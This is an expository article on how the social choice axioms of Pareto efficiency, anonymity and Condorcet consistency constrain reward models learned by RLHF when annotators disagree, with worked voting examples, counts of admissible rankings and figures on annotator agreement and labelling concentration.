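# How much Pareto efficiency, anonymity and Condorcet consistency constrain a learned reward when annotators disagree

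## Annotator comparisons, learned rewards and the three axioms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' output. Annotators compare responses, and a reward model fitted to their comparisons gives any response a numerical score, called the reward. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. Annotators often disagree, so fitting the reward model requires some way of resolving their disagreements.

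Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions, and its standards for judging methods of combining them are called axioms. Three of the best known are Pareto efficiency (the result follows the annotators wherever they are unanimous), anonymity (it doesn't matter who holds which preference) and Condorcet consistency (any option that beats each of the others by majority is ranked first). How much we learn about a reward model from its passing all three depends a good deal on their exact wording, because Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency each apply only under a condition that the annotators may not meet.

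### From a comparison to a reward

A language model receives a prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article, and writes two responses. An annotator reads both and picks the better one. Some projects ask for a ranking of several responses and then split it into pairs. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant of this process, a written list of principles guides the comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter, so one voter prefers the more helpful response and another the less toxic one. Here, "annotator" means either a person or a principle, since the mathematics is the same.

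The usual tool for turning comparisons into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests that also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of responses a and b, the model sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Only the difference in reward matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which comes to the same thing as minimising the loss

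L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)))).

The sum has one term per comparison, where y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. A term is near zero when the chosen response has a much higher reward. When the rejected response has the higher reward, the term grows roughly linearly with the gap between them.

In practice the reward function is a neural network, so it can score responses that no annotator has seen. A second stage trains the language model to produce responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

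### Why the fit is a vote

If 60% of the recorded choices between responses a and b favour a, the loss on that pair is smallest when r(a) − r(b) = log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. This split could come from annotators who all have the same faint preference for a and pick it six times in ten, or from a population in which 60% always pick a and 40% always pick b. The loss and the fitted reward are the same in both cases.

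Annotators in the first population share one preference, so fitting the reward is ordinary estimation and their errors average out. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out that the standard method assumes such noisy readings of a common truth, and they argue that this assumption does not suit questions where people disagree because their values differ. The second population has no common preference to estimate, but the fit still returns a single number, which determines whose view prevails.

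*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains an assistant to help school students with college admissions and asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most of the customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to responses that mention it. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but students who need the grant may never hear of it. Nobody chose to let the majority's preference decide the matter; that was a result of the loss function. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every objective for learning from preferences defines a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers had one in mind.

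In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) separate two problems that reward model training handles together: generalising from the responses in the data to all other responses, and aggregating many people's preferences into one score. The axioms concern aggregation, but Dai and Fleisig wrote that research on RLHF had dealt almost exclusively with generalisation.

### Profiles, win rates and the Borda count

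To see which decision rule the Bradley–Terry loss contains, we fix one prompt and a finite set of m responses, and assume that every annotator has ranked all of them. The profile is the full list of these rankings. The win rate w(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b, so w(a, b) + w(b, a) = 1 when there are no ties. A reward function also ranks the responses, from highest reward to lowest, and we can compare that ranking with the profile. The profile is an idealisation that lets us state the axioms. Real datasets rarely contain one because, as Dai and Fleisig stress, each annotator sees only a few of the responses, and only a few annotators see each response.

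Win rates may not fit any ranking, even when every annotator is consistent. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green; Bob ranks them green, red, blue; Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

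The Borda count avoids cycles by scoring each response by its average win rate against the others. In the cycle above, every colour scores one half, so all three tie.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss in RLHF's reward-fitting step ranks responses exactly by Borda count. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, that all pairs of responses are equally likely to be compared, and that the reward function can give each response any score.

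The proof is short. At the minimum, a small change to the reward of any one response leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Working out that derivative gives, for every response a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ w(a, c), with both sums over all c other than a.

The right side is the Borda count of a multiplied by m − 1, and the left side is the fitted model's prediction of the same total. The fit therefore reproduces each response's average win rate exactly, though it can be wrong about particular pairs. Adding ½ to both sides, as if a had also been compared with itself, turns the left side into f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) and the sum runs over all m responses c. The function f is strictly increasing and is the same for every response, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

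The identity long predates language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, then through Bradley and Terry and several later rediscoveries. Most of these researchers assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data, but the result holds without that assumption, which matters when annotators disagree.

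Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked it on synthetic data. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own value to everyone, while an option above 0.8 was worth twice its value to half the population and nothing to the other half. Average utility therefore rises steadily across the range, but the learned reward followed the Borda count, which drops at 0.8. It drops because an option that half the population ranks at the bottom loses half its comparisons, however much the other half likes it.

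*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the theorem's equivalence may fail when comparisons are spread unevenly across pairs. The loss may also have no minimum at finite rewards. If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward goes to infinity. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* analyses when this happens, and Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid it by adding a small penalty on large rewards, which leaves the Borda ordering intact. The theorem also assumes that each response can be scored independently. This is its most artificial condition, since a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters.

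### What each axiom demands

Pareto efficiency requires that r(a) > r(b) whenever w(a, b) = 1, meaning that every annotator prefers a to b. Such a pair is unanimous. Ge and colleagues call the axiom a basic requirement that every standard voting method meets. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit also meets it, by the Borda equivalence. If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who ranks b above a third response also ranks a above it. So a does at least as well as b against every other response and beats b itself, which gives a the higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail when the reward model has to work from fixed features of the responses.

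Anonymity requires the learned reward to stay the same however the rankings are permuted among the annotators. It is a condition on the procedure, so it cannot be checked from a single reward and a single profile. Any procedure that uses only win rates satisfies it, because win rates do not record who made each comparison. The Bradley–Terry loss does not depend on this information either. In practice, anonymity does not guarantee annotators equal influence. An annotator who labels ten times as many pairs as a colleague contributes ten times as many terms to the loss, but anonymity still holds because swapping the names on their labels leaves the reward unchanged.

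A response c* is a Condorcet winner if w(c*, c) > ½ for every other response c. If there is one, Condorcet consistency requires r(c*) > r(c) for every other c.

Pairwise majority consistency extends the idea to the whole ranking. If there is a ranking that places a above b exactly when w(a, b) > ½, the reward must induce it. At most one such ranking can exist. For restricted reward models, Ge and colleagues impose this requirement only when some reward in the permitted class can produce the ranking.

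When the majorities in a profile form a ranking, Condorcet consistency is weaker than pairwise majority consistency, because the top of that ranking is a Condorcet winner. It is not weaker in general, although writers on the subject usually describe it that way, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) does too. Suppose one response beats three others by majority, and those three form a cycle. Pairwise majority consistency then requires nothing, but Condorcet consistency still requires the winner to come first. One of the paper's lemmas relies on this difference. A method that drops every majority constraint as soon as a cycle appears satisfies Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency but can fail Condorcet consistency.

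Dai and Fleisig have proposed versions of these axioms for scores, with a minimum margin and guarantees for unseen responses and unseen annotators. The definitions above, like classical Condorcet consistency, count how many annotators prefer one response to another. Dai and Fleisig's Condorcet consistency instead compares responses by the average strength of preference across the population, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with mild ones.

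### The "if" clauses

Every axiom except anonymity is conditional. Pareto efficiency requires the reward to follow the annotators on any pair where they all agree, Condorcet consistency requires it to rank a Condorcet winner first if one exists, and pairwise majority consistency requires it to adopt the majority ranking if the pairwise majorities form one. When an axiom's condition fails, any reward satisfies it. Nasipuri and colleagues call pairwise majority consistency "vacuous" when the majorities contain a cycle, and the word applies equally well to Pareto efficiency when no pair is unanimous and to Condorcet consistency when there is no Condorcet winner.

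Disagreement among just three annotators, Ana, Bob and Carla, is enough for all six rankings of the three colours to satisfy every axiom. The three don't all agree on any pair of colours, and their majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Knowing that a reward model satisfied the axioms here would therefore give no information about the model.

A proof that a method fails an axiom is therefore a different kind of evidence from one trained model passing it. A method satisfies an axiom only if it does so on every possible profile, so one counterexample, however rare, is enough to show that it fails. A pass by one reward model concerns only the profile at hand, and is informative only to the extent that the axiom's conditions hold there. Hollender and Kraiczy remark that agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of annotators grows, which is one reason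 they find Pareto efficiency more pressing for a short list of principles than for a large group of people. Halpern and colleagues do not expect perfect unanimity to be common, but they defend Pareto efficiency because a method that violates it overrides the strongest signal of consensus the data could contain.

### Five people and three colours

When the conditions do hold, the majority axioms constrain the learned reward, and an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit can violate them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. The table gives each colour's win rates, its Borda count, and its reward from solving the Bradley–Terry equations for this profile with green's reward set to zero.

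| Colour | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 100% | 40% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| Blue | 60% | 60% | – | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Green | 0% | – | 40% | 0.20 | 0 |

Blue is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of three of the five annotators. The majorities also form a complete ranking (blue, red, green), so both majority axioms apply and require blue at the top. The fit puts red there instead. Its reward gap between red and blue implies that 58% of annotators prefer red, but only 40% do. Pareto efficiency requires red to rank above green, because every annotator prefers red to green, and the fit ranks them that way.

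Red ranks first only because green is among the options. All five annotators prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green. When the comparisons are averaged, red's larger margin over green makes up for its loss to blue. Without green, the same annotators, with the same opinions of red and blue, produce a reward that ranks blue first.

The effect can occur without unanimity. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which response A beats each of B and C with 60% of the vote, but B beats C with 90% and gets the highest reward. A Condorcet winner can lose first place in this way, but it can never come last. It wins more than half the vote against every rival, so its Borda count is above one half, which is the average over all responses.

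How the dataset records the votes matters as much as the loss. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce the annotators' votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting. The fit then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the five-person example above, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, and both majority axioms hold. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF also satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency when only one annotator judges each pair. Every recorded win rate in such data is 0 or 1, so a response that wins all its recorded comparisons also has the highest Borda count. However, the data cannot show whether the person who judged a pair agreed with the majority of annotators.

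## What the axioms require of one learned reward

A method must satisfy an axiom on every profile, but we can check a trained reward model only on the profile it was trained on. Many other rankings may also satisfy the stated axioms on that profile. We call the full set of rankings that satisfy them on a given profile the admissible set. The larger this set is, the less we learn from finding that a particular reward is in it.

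A model can also do well on the profiles in a test set but break the axioms elsewhere. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes an audit by Hornischer and Terzopoulou of neural networks that had learned to imitate standard voting rules. The networks predicted the rules' results accurately, but on profiles unlike their training data they often violated the axioms that define those rules. One likely reason is that many axioms constrain only rare profiles, which a finite training sample may never include. The review lists certifying that learned methods satisfy axioms as an open problem.

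### Five annotators and four responses

Suppose five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and D, best first, as ABDC, BCAD, CADB, BACD and CBAD. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways without ties.

All five annotators agree on only one pair, preferring A to D. Half of the 24 rankings put A above D, so Pareto efficiency leaves 12. It still allows rankings that contradict a near-unanimous preference. Four of the five annotators prefer B to D, and four prefer C to D, but ADBC, which puts D above both, is one of the 12.

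B beats A and C by three votes to two and D by four to one, so B is the Condorcet winner and must come first. That leaves BACD, BADC and BCAD. C also beats A by three votes to two, and both beat D, so the majorities form the ranking BCAD, which is the only ranking that pairwise majority consistency allows.

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit to this profile would put B first and D last, with A and C tied between them, because the Borda counts of A, B, C and D are 0.60, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.13. The fit satisfies Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency, but it fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires C to be strictly above A.

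Now suppose the fourth annotator swaps only A and B, changing BACD to ABCD. A now beats B by three votes to two, B still beats C, and C still beats A. These three responses form a Condorcet cycle and each beats D, so no response beats all the others. Neither majority axiom then constrains the reward, and the admissible set grows back to 12.

| Axioms imposed | Rankings left, original profile | Rankings left after the swap |
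|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 24 |
| Pareto efficiency | 12 | 12 |
| Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency | 3 | 12 |
| The same two and pairwise majority consistency | 1 | 12 |

Annotators may well change their minds this much from one day to the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave on pairs of similar prompts in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. The median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs. Some of the differences may be justified, since the prompts were not identical. Even so, an admissible set computed from one round of labels could look quite different after a second round.

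### Why anonymity excludes no single output

The count above did not use anonymity, because anonymity rules out no further rankings on a single profile. If a ranking σ orders every unanimous pair in a profile P as the annotators do, and puts the Condorcet winner first when there is one, then some method satisfies all three axioms and returns σ on P.

We can build this method explicitly. On P, and on every profile that differs from P only by an exchange of the annotators' names, the method returns σ. On all other profiles it uses Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking τ that disagrees least with the annotators. The total disagreement is

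K(τ) = Σ n(b, a), summed over all pairs with a above b in τ,

where n(b, a) is the number of annotators who prefer b to a. If several rankings tie for the lowest total, the method takes the first of them in alphabetical order.

Kemeny's rule is anonymous because K depends only on counts. It is also Condorcet consistent. If a ranking does not put the Condorcet winner first, moving the winner to the top changes only its order relative to the responses that were above it. A majority prefers the winner to each of those responses, so the move lowers K. Every ranking that minimises K therefore puts the Condorcet winner first.

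The argument for Pareto efficiency is similar. Suppose every annotator prefers a to b but a ranking has b above a. Swapping them makes the ranking agree with everyone about that pair. The only other pairs affected involve a response x ranked between them, where the order changes from b, x, a to a, x, b. An annotator who also places x between a and b disagreed with the old order on both of x's pairs and agrees with the new order on both. An annotator who places x above both or below both disagrees with each order on one of x's pairs. Every annotator therefore disagrees with the new ranking on fewer pairs, so K is lower.

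That leaves the profiles on which the method returns σ. Exchanging the annotators' names does not change which pairs are unanimous or which response is the Condorcet winner. So σ satisfies both axioms on all of these profiles, and the method returns it on all of them, as anonymity requires. This completes the proof, which also works if pairwise majority consistency is added to the list, because Kemeny's rule returns the majority ranking whenever there is one.

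Such a method is contrived, since it follows a reasonable rule on every dataset except one, where it returns an output we chose in advance. But the three axioms don't exclude it, and doing so requires a further axiom that relates the method's outputs on different profiles.

Neutrality is one such axiom. It requires that swapping the names of the responses in the profile swaps them the same way in the result and changes nothing else. In the colour cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, replacing red with blue, blue with green and green with red gives the same three rankings, held by different people. An anonymous and neutral method must then give a result that this replacement leaves unchanged, and the only such result is a three-way tie. Anonymity can therefore constrain a single output when combined with neutrality, but this argument needs a perfectly symmetrical profile, which a large group of annotators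 would rarely produce.

### The same reward on two datasets

The admissible set depends on the profile, so the same reward can satisfy the axioms on one dataset and violate them on another. In the earlier example of five people and three colours, the Bradley–Terry fit put red first, although blue was the Condorcet winner. In a different group of five, two people could rank the colours red, blue, green; two could rank them blue, red, green; and one could rank them green, red, blue. Red would then be the Condorcet winner, beating blue by three votes to two and green by four to one, and blue would beat green by four to one.

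The Borda counts are again 0.70, 0.60 and 0.20. The fit depends on the win rates only through these averages, so it returns the same three rewards. For the new group, however, these rewards satisfy every axiom, including pairwise majority consistency.

*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026) gives the general result that for any option with an above-average Borda score, there is a profile with exactly the same Borda scores in which that option is the Condorcet winner. An auditor therefore needs the win rates as well as the fitted rewards to tell whether the Condorcet winner has the highest reward.

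### What the axioms exclude across all profiles

The axioms still rule out many methods. Condorcet consistency alone excludes every positional scoring rule, meaning any method that awards points for each place in an annotator's ranking and adds them up. Plurality, for example, gives one point for first place and none for the rest. With three alternatives, the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third, up to a constant factor.

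One profile of 17 annotators is enough to prove this:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | a | b | c |
| 3 | c | a | b |
| 4 | b | a | c |
| 4 | b | c | a |

Response a beats b by nine votes to eight and c by ten to seven, so a is the Condorcet winner. Let the three places be worth s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ points. Response a has 6 first places, 7 seconds and 4 thirds, while b has 8, 6 and 3. So b's total minus a's is 2s₁ − s₂ − s₃, which is never negative, and no choice of points puts a strictly ahead of b. The same calculation holds for more than three responses if everyone ranks the extra ones at the bottom.

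The unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks by Borda count, so it belongs to this family and fails Condorcet consistency as a method, however well it does on one dataset. A fairly small change to the Borda count avoids the problem. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* studies methods that eliminate options in rounds and recompute the Borda scores for those that remain. A Condorcet winner scores above average in every set of options that contains it, so a method that eliminates only options at or below the average always keeps it.

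For two responses, a and b, the classical result is Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is the only method that is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if the result is a tie or a win for a, and one annotator then switches from b to a, the result must be a win for a. When the number of annotators is even, the proof is short. Anonymity reduces the profile to the number of votes on each side, neutrality makes an even split a tie, and positive responsiveness gives the win to whichever side then gains a vote.

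The theorem needs anonymity because no other condition excludes a method that always copies the first annotator, which is neutral and positively responsive. With two responses, Condorcet consistency alone also leads to majority rule, since the Condorcet winner is the response that most annotators prefer, so only one ranking is admissible unless the vote is tied.

With three or more responses, Pareto efficiency and anonymity conflict with independence of irrelevant alternatives, another condition that many people find attractive. Independence requires that the order of two responses depend only on how each annotator orders those two. Kenneth Arrow proved that if a method returns a ranking for every profile and satisfies both Pareto efficiency and independence, then it has a dictator, an annotator whose preferences the method adopts on every profile. An anonymous method for two or more annotators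 cannot have a dictator, so if it returns a ranking for every profile and satisfies Pareto efficiency, it must violate independence.

Condorcet consistency conflicts with independence even without Pareto efficiency, as the colour cycle shows. Two of Ana, Bob and Carla prefer red to blue. Suppose all three moved green to the bottom of their rankings and kept their opinions of red and blue. Red would then be the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent method would rank it above blue. By independence, the method must also rank red above blue in the original cycle, because nobody's opinion of that pair has changed. The same argument puts blue above green and green above red, and no ranking can satisfy all three requirements.

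Any method that satisfies the three axioms must therefore sometimes let opinions about a third response affect the order of two others. The Bradley–Terry fit does this too, as when the presence of green moved red above blue. This is easy to overlook because the finished reward model scores each response separately, but its scores still depend on other responses through the comparisons in its training data.

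Dai and Fleisig warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that direct public input is unworkable, since the properties worth requiring depend on the decision being made. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats impossibility results like Arrow's as suggestive for RLHF but not decisive, because a reward model has to score an open-ended space of responses and the language model that produces them changes as the data comes in.

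### How often the Borda count finds the Condorcet winner

The 17-annotator profile is one example of the Borda count missing a Condorcet winner, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Voting theorists measure how often a method succeeds by its Condorcet efficiency, which is the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner in which the method ranks that winner first. In *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, Bruns and Ichim (2021) calculated it for very large electorates, assuming that every possible tally of rankings is equally likely.

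Their calculation is geometric. Five options have 120 possible rankings, so the shares of voters who hold each ranking define a point in a 119-dimensional shape. A is the Condorcet winner if these shares satisfy one set of linear inequalities, and has the highest Borda count if they satisfy another. The probability that both are true is the fraction of the shape's volume that satisfies both sets.

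| Number of options | Borda count | Borda count, then a majority vote between the top two | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 87% | 99.6% | 74% |
| 5 | 85% | 99.1% | 61% |

A Condorcet winner that reaches the final vote always wins it, so the middle column shows how often the Borda count ranks the Condorcet winner in its top two. With five options, the Borda count fails to rank the Condorcet winner first in about 15% of cases, and in roughly 94% of those it ranks the winner second. Bruns and Ichim conjecture that efficiency continues to fall as options are added. This matters for reward models, which have to compare far more than five responses.

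The assumption that all tallies are equally likely doesn't describe any actual group of people. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) measured the same quantity on real rankings and found an overall efficiency of 88% for the Borda count. Where the voters nearly agreed, every method tested reached 95% or more. The Borda count did worst on rankings from Formula 1 races and seasons, at 77%. None of these datasets contains rankings of language model responses, so the figures give only a rough idea of how often a Bradley–Terry fit would put the wrong response first.

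The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option by majority, but plurality can (*Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, 2026). *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) explains that a Condorcet loser's Borda score is below the average, so some other option must score higher.

### Anonymity when some annotators do most of the labelling

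The pooled Bradley–Terry loss is anonymous, but it weights annotators in proportion to the number of labels they supply, so someone with 1,000 labels has a hundred times the weight of someone with 10. The formal axiom does not cover this because it is defined for settings where every annotator submits one complete ranking.

Suppose 51 annotators label pairs that each contain a short response and a long one. One annotator always prefers the short response and labels 1,000 pairs. The other 50 always prefer the long one and label 10 pairs each. Short responses win 1,000 of the 1,500 comparisons, so the fit gives them a reward about 0.69 higher than long ones, even though 50 of the 51 annotators prefer long responses.

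Published figures show that this kind of concentration occurs in practice:

- *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes Anthropic's data collection for an early assistant. When the company chose which crowdworkers to keep working with, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. The researchers gave every comparison equal weight.
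- *WebGPT* (2021) trained a model to answer questions with the help of a web browser. Of its 56 contractors, the top five supplied around half of the data, which included demonstrations as well as comparisons. On average, each of the five supplied about ten times as much as each of the other 51.
- Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, report that a small number of "power users" produced a significant share of a dataset built by more than 13,500 volunteers. They say that the values of these users are probably over-represented.

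*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found the same pattern before RLHF, in large image-labelling projects where roughly a fifth of the workers did four fifths of the work. An image label often has a right answer, so a prolific worker who is accurate does no harm. But Anthropic's crowdworkers largely used their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, so both the accuracy and the tastes of a prolific worker affected the reward.

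A developer who wants each annotator to count equally can divide each person's loss by the number of comparisons they made:

L = Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−dᵢⱼ)).

Here nᵢ is the number of comparisons by annotator i, and dᵢⱼ is the reward of the response they chose in comparison j minus the reward of the one they rejected. In the example with 51 annotators, long responses would then win 50 votes to 1, and their reward would be about 3.9 higher than that of short ones. Reweighting adds noise because a careless annotator with 10 labels now has as much weight as a careful one with 1,000. The pooled and reweighted losses are both anonymous, so anonymity is no reason to prefer one over the other.

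Reweighting also doesn't give everyone a say on every prompt. A prolific annotator may label thousands of prompts that their colleagues never see, which leaves no other votes on those prompts to weight more heavily. OpenAssistant avoided part of this problem by collecting rankings from several people for the same set of responses and merging them with a variant of Tideman's method. The original method accepts majority preferences from the largest margin down and skips any that would complete a cycle, which makes it Condorcet consistent. Each ranker counts once within a set of responses, but prolific annotators can still rank many more sets than anyone else.

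## How often annotators are unanimous, and how many rankings that leaves

In the ABCD example, the five annotators agreed on only one pair of responses, so Pareto efficiency left 12 of the 24 possible rankings. On another profile it might leave a single ranking or all 24. The number depends on how many pairs the annotators agree on and how those pairs connect.

### Counting the admissible rankings

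If every annotator prefers a to b and b to c, then every annotator also prefers a to c. The unanimous pairs therefore form a partial order, which is like a ranking but can leave some pairs undecided. Pareto efficiency allows exactly the complete rankings that agree with this partial order, called its linear extensions.

There are m! ways to rank m responses without ties, and half of them remain admissible when annotators agree unanimously on one pair. If they agree on k pairs that have no responses in common, m!/2^k rankings remain. Pairs that form a chain rule out more rankings. If everyone ranks the same k + 1 responses in the same order, only one of the (k + 1)! orders of those responses is admissible, so m!/(k + 1)! rankings remain. For example, agreement that a is above b and b is above c divides the count by six, while agreement on two separate pairs divides it by four.

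| What all annotators agree on, among four responses | Rankings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| One pair | 12 |
| One response is better than two others | 8 |
| Two pairs with no response in common | 6 |
| One response is better than the other three | 6 |
| The order of three responses | 4 |
| The order of all four | 1 |

No fast method is known for counting linear extensions when there are many responses. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that the problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems. This matters little for one prompt, because annotators rarely rank more than a few responses. A computer can count the extensions for 20 responses by working through the roughly one million subsets and building each subset's count from those of smaller subsets.

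Each annotator's own ranking is one of the linear extensions, since it contains every unanimous pair. A reward that copies one annotator therefore satisfies Pareto efficiency on every profile. If annotators disagree about a pair, admissible rankings can order it either way, so the axiom fixes the order of only the unanimous pairs.

### Annotators who rank at random

As a benchmark, suppose n annotators rank the responses independently and every ranking is equally likely. Each of the other n − 1 annotators agrees with the first on a given pair with probability ½, so all n agree with probability 2^(1−n). That is 6.25% for five annotators and about 0.2% for ten.

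We can also ask how many responses could still come first. A response is undominated if no other response is unanimously preferred to it, and these are the only responses that Pareto efficiency allows at the top. If A(m, n) is the expected number of undominated responses among m, then

A(m, n) = Σ A(k, n − 1)/k, summed over k from 1 to m, with A(m, 1) = 1.

This is because only the k − 1 responses above the first annotator's kth-ranked response can dominate it, and one of them does so if all the other annotators also prefer it. The kth-ranked response is therefore undominated exactly when it is undominated among the first annotator's top k according to the other n − 1 annotators. On average, A(k, n − 1) of those k responses are undominated according to these annotators, and each is equally likely to be among them, so the probability that the kth-ranked response is undominated is A(k, n −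 1)/k.

The table gives the results for four responses. The third column is the average number of linear extensions over all possible profiles.

| Annotators | Chance that a pair is unanimous | Average rankings left, out of 24 | Average undominated responses, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 6.3 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 25% | 12.5 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 20.3 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 23.9 | 3.99 |

With ten such annotators, Pareto efficiency rules out no rankings on nearly every profile. It rules out more when there are more responses to rank, because each response has more rivals that might dominate it. With five random annotators and 100 responses, the recursion gives about 44 undominated responses, so more than half of the 100 could not come first.

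### From pairwise agreement to unanimity

Real annotators agree more often than this. Studies usually report how often two annotators agree, so we need to convert that figure into a unanimity rate.

With three annotators and no ties, the average agreement between two annotators determines exactly how often all three are unanimous. Their votes on a pair of responses either all match or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees. If q is the average agreement between two annotators and u is the share of response pairs on which all three agree, then q = u + (1 − u)/3, so u = (3q − 1)/2. If two annotators agree 73% of the time on average, all three are unanimous on 59.5% of response pairs.

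Larger groups require a model. Suppose that on every pair each annotator independently takes the more popular side with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability q = p² + (1 − p)², which gives

p = (1 + √(2q − 1))/2.

If q is 73%, each annotator takes the popular side about 84% of the time. All n annotators agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, which comes to 42% for five annotators and 17% for ten.

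| Agreement between two annotators | Three unanimous | Five unanimous | Ten unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 34% | 14% | 2% |
| 73% | 60% | 42% | 17% |
| 78% | 67% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 85% | 76% | 58% |

The model assumes that all pairs are equally contested, which is unlikely. At the other extreme, everyone might give the same answer on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Two annotators would still agree 73% of the time, but five would be unanimous on 49% of pairs and ten on 46%. At a given level of pairwise agreement, uneven difficulty makes unanimity more common, and the effect is much larger for ten annotators than for five.

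The model also assumes that annotators vote independently, which fails if they belong to camps that tend to vote together. Without that assumption, 73% agreement among five people means only that they are unanimous on between 32.5% and 55% of pairs. The lower figure applies if they split four to one on all the other pairs, and the upper figure if they split three to two.

Annotators sometimes disagree because people don't always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this figure if each answer matched the person's settled preference 80% of the time. Five people with identical settled preferences would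 then give unanimous answers on only 33% of pairs. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and it ignores the option to answer that the responses were about the same. But it suggests that annotators' settled preferences can be unanimous on many pairs where their recorded labels are not.

A single dissenter cancels a Pareto constraint, so one annotator who clicks at random removes half of the unanimous pairs on average. A less fragile axiom would tolerate one dissenter in five. In the model with 73% agreement, at least four of the five annotators agree on 82% of pairs, about twice as many as are unanimous. With four responses, these relaxed constraints cannot form a cycle, because each annotator can agree with at most three of the four preferences in a cycle of four. At least one of those preferences therefore has no more than 75% support, below the required 80%. In the ABCD example,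 the relaxed axiom would put D last and leave 6 rankings instead of 12.

### What the datasets record

Two datasets from 2024 have several annotators for every pair of responses. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs, and four people judged each one, choosing a response or declaring a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people scored each response separately for helpfulness, and the difference between a person's two scores shows which response they preferred. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

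The other 61% and 76% are upper limits on how often annotators were unanimous. They include ties and mild disagreements, because the researchers did not count a pair as diverging if all the preferences annotators expressed were slight. Measuring unanimity in the public version of HelpSteer2 gives too high a figure, because its creators removed pairs with high disagreement before releasing it.

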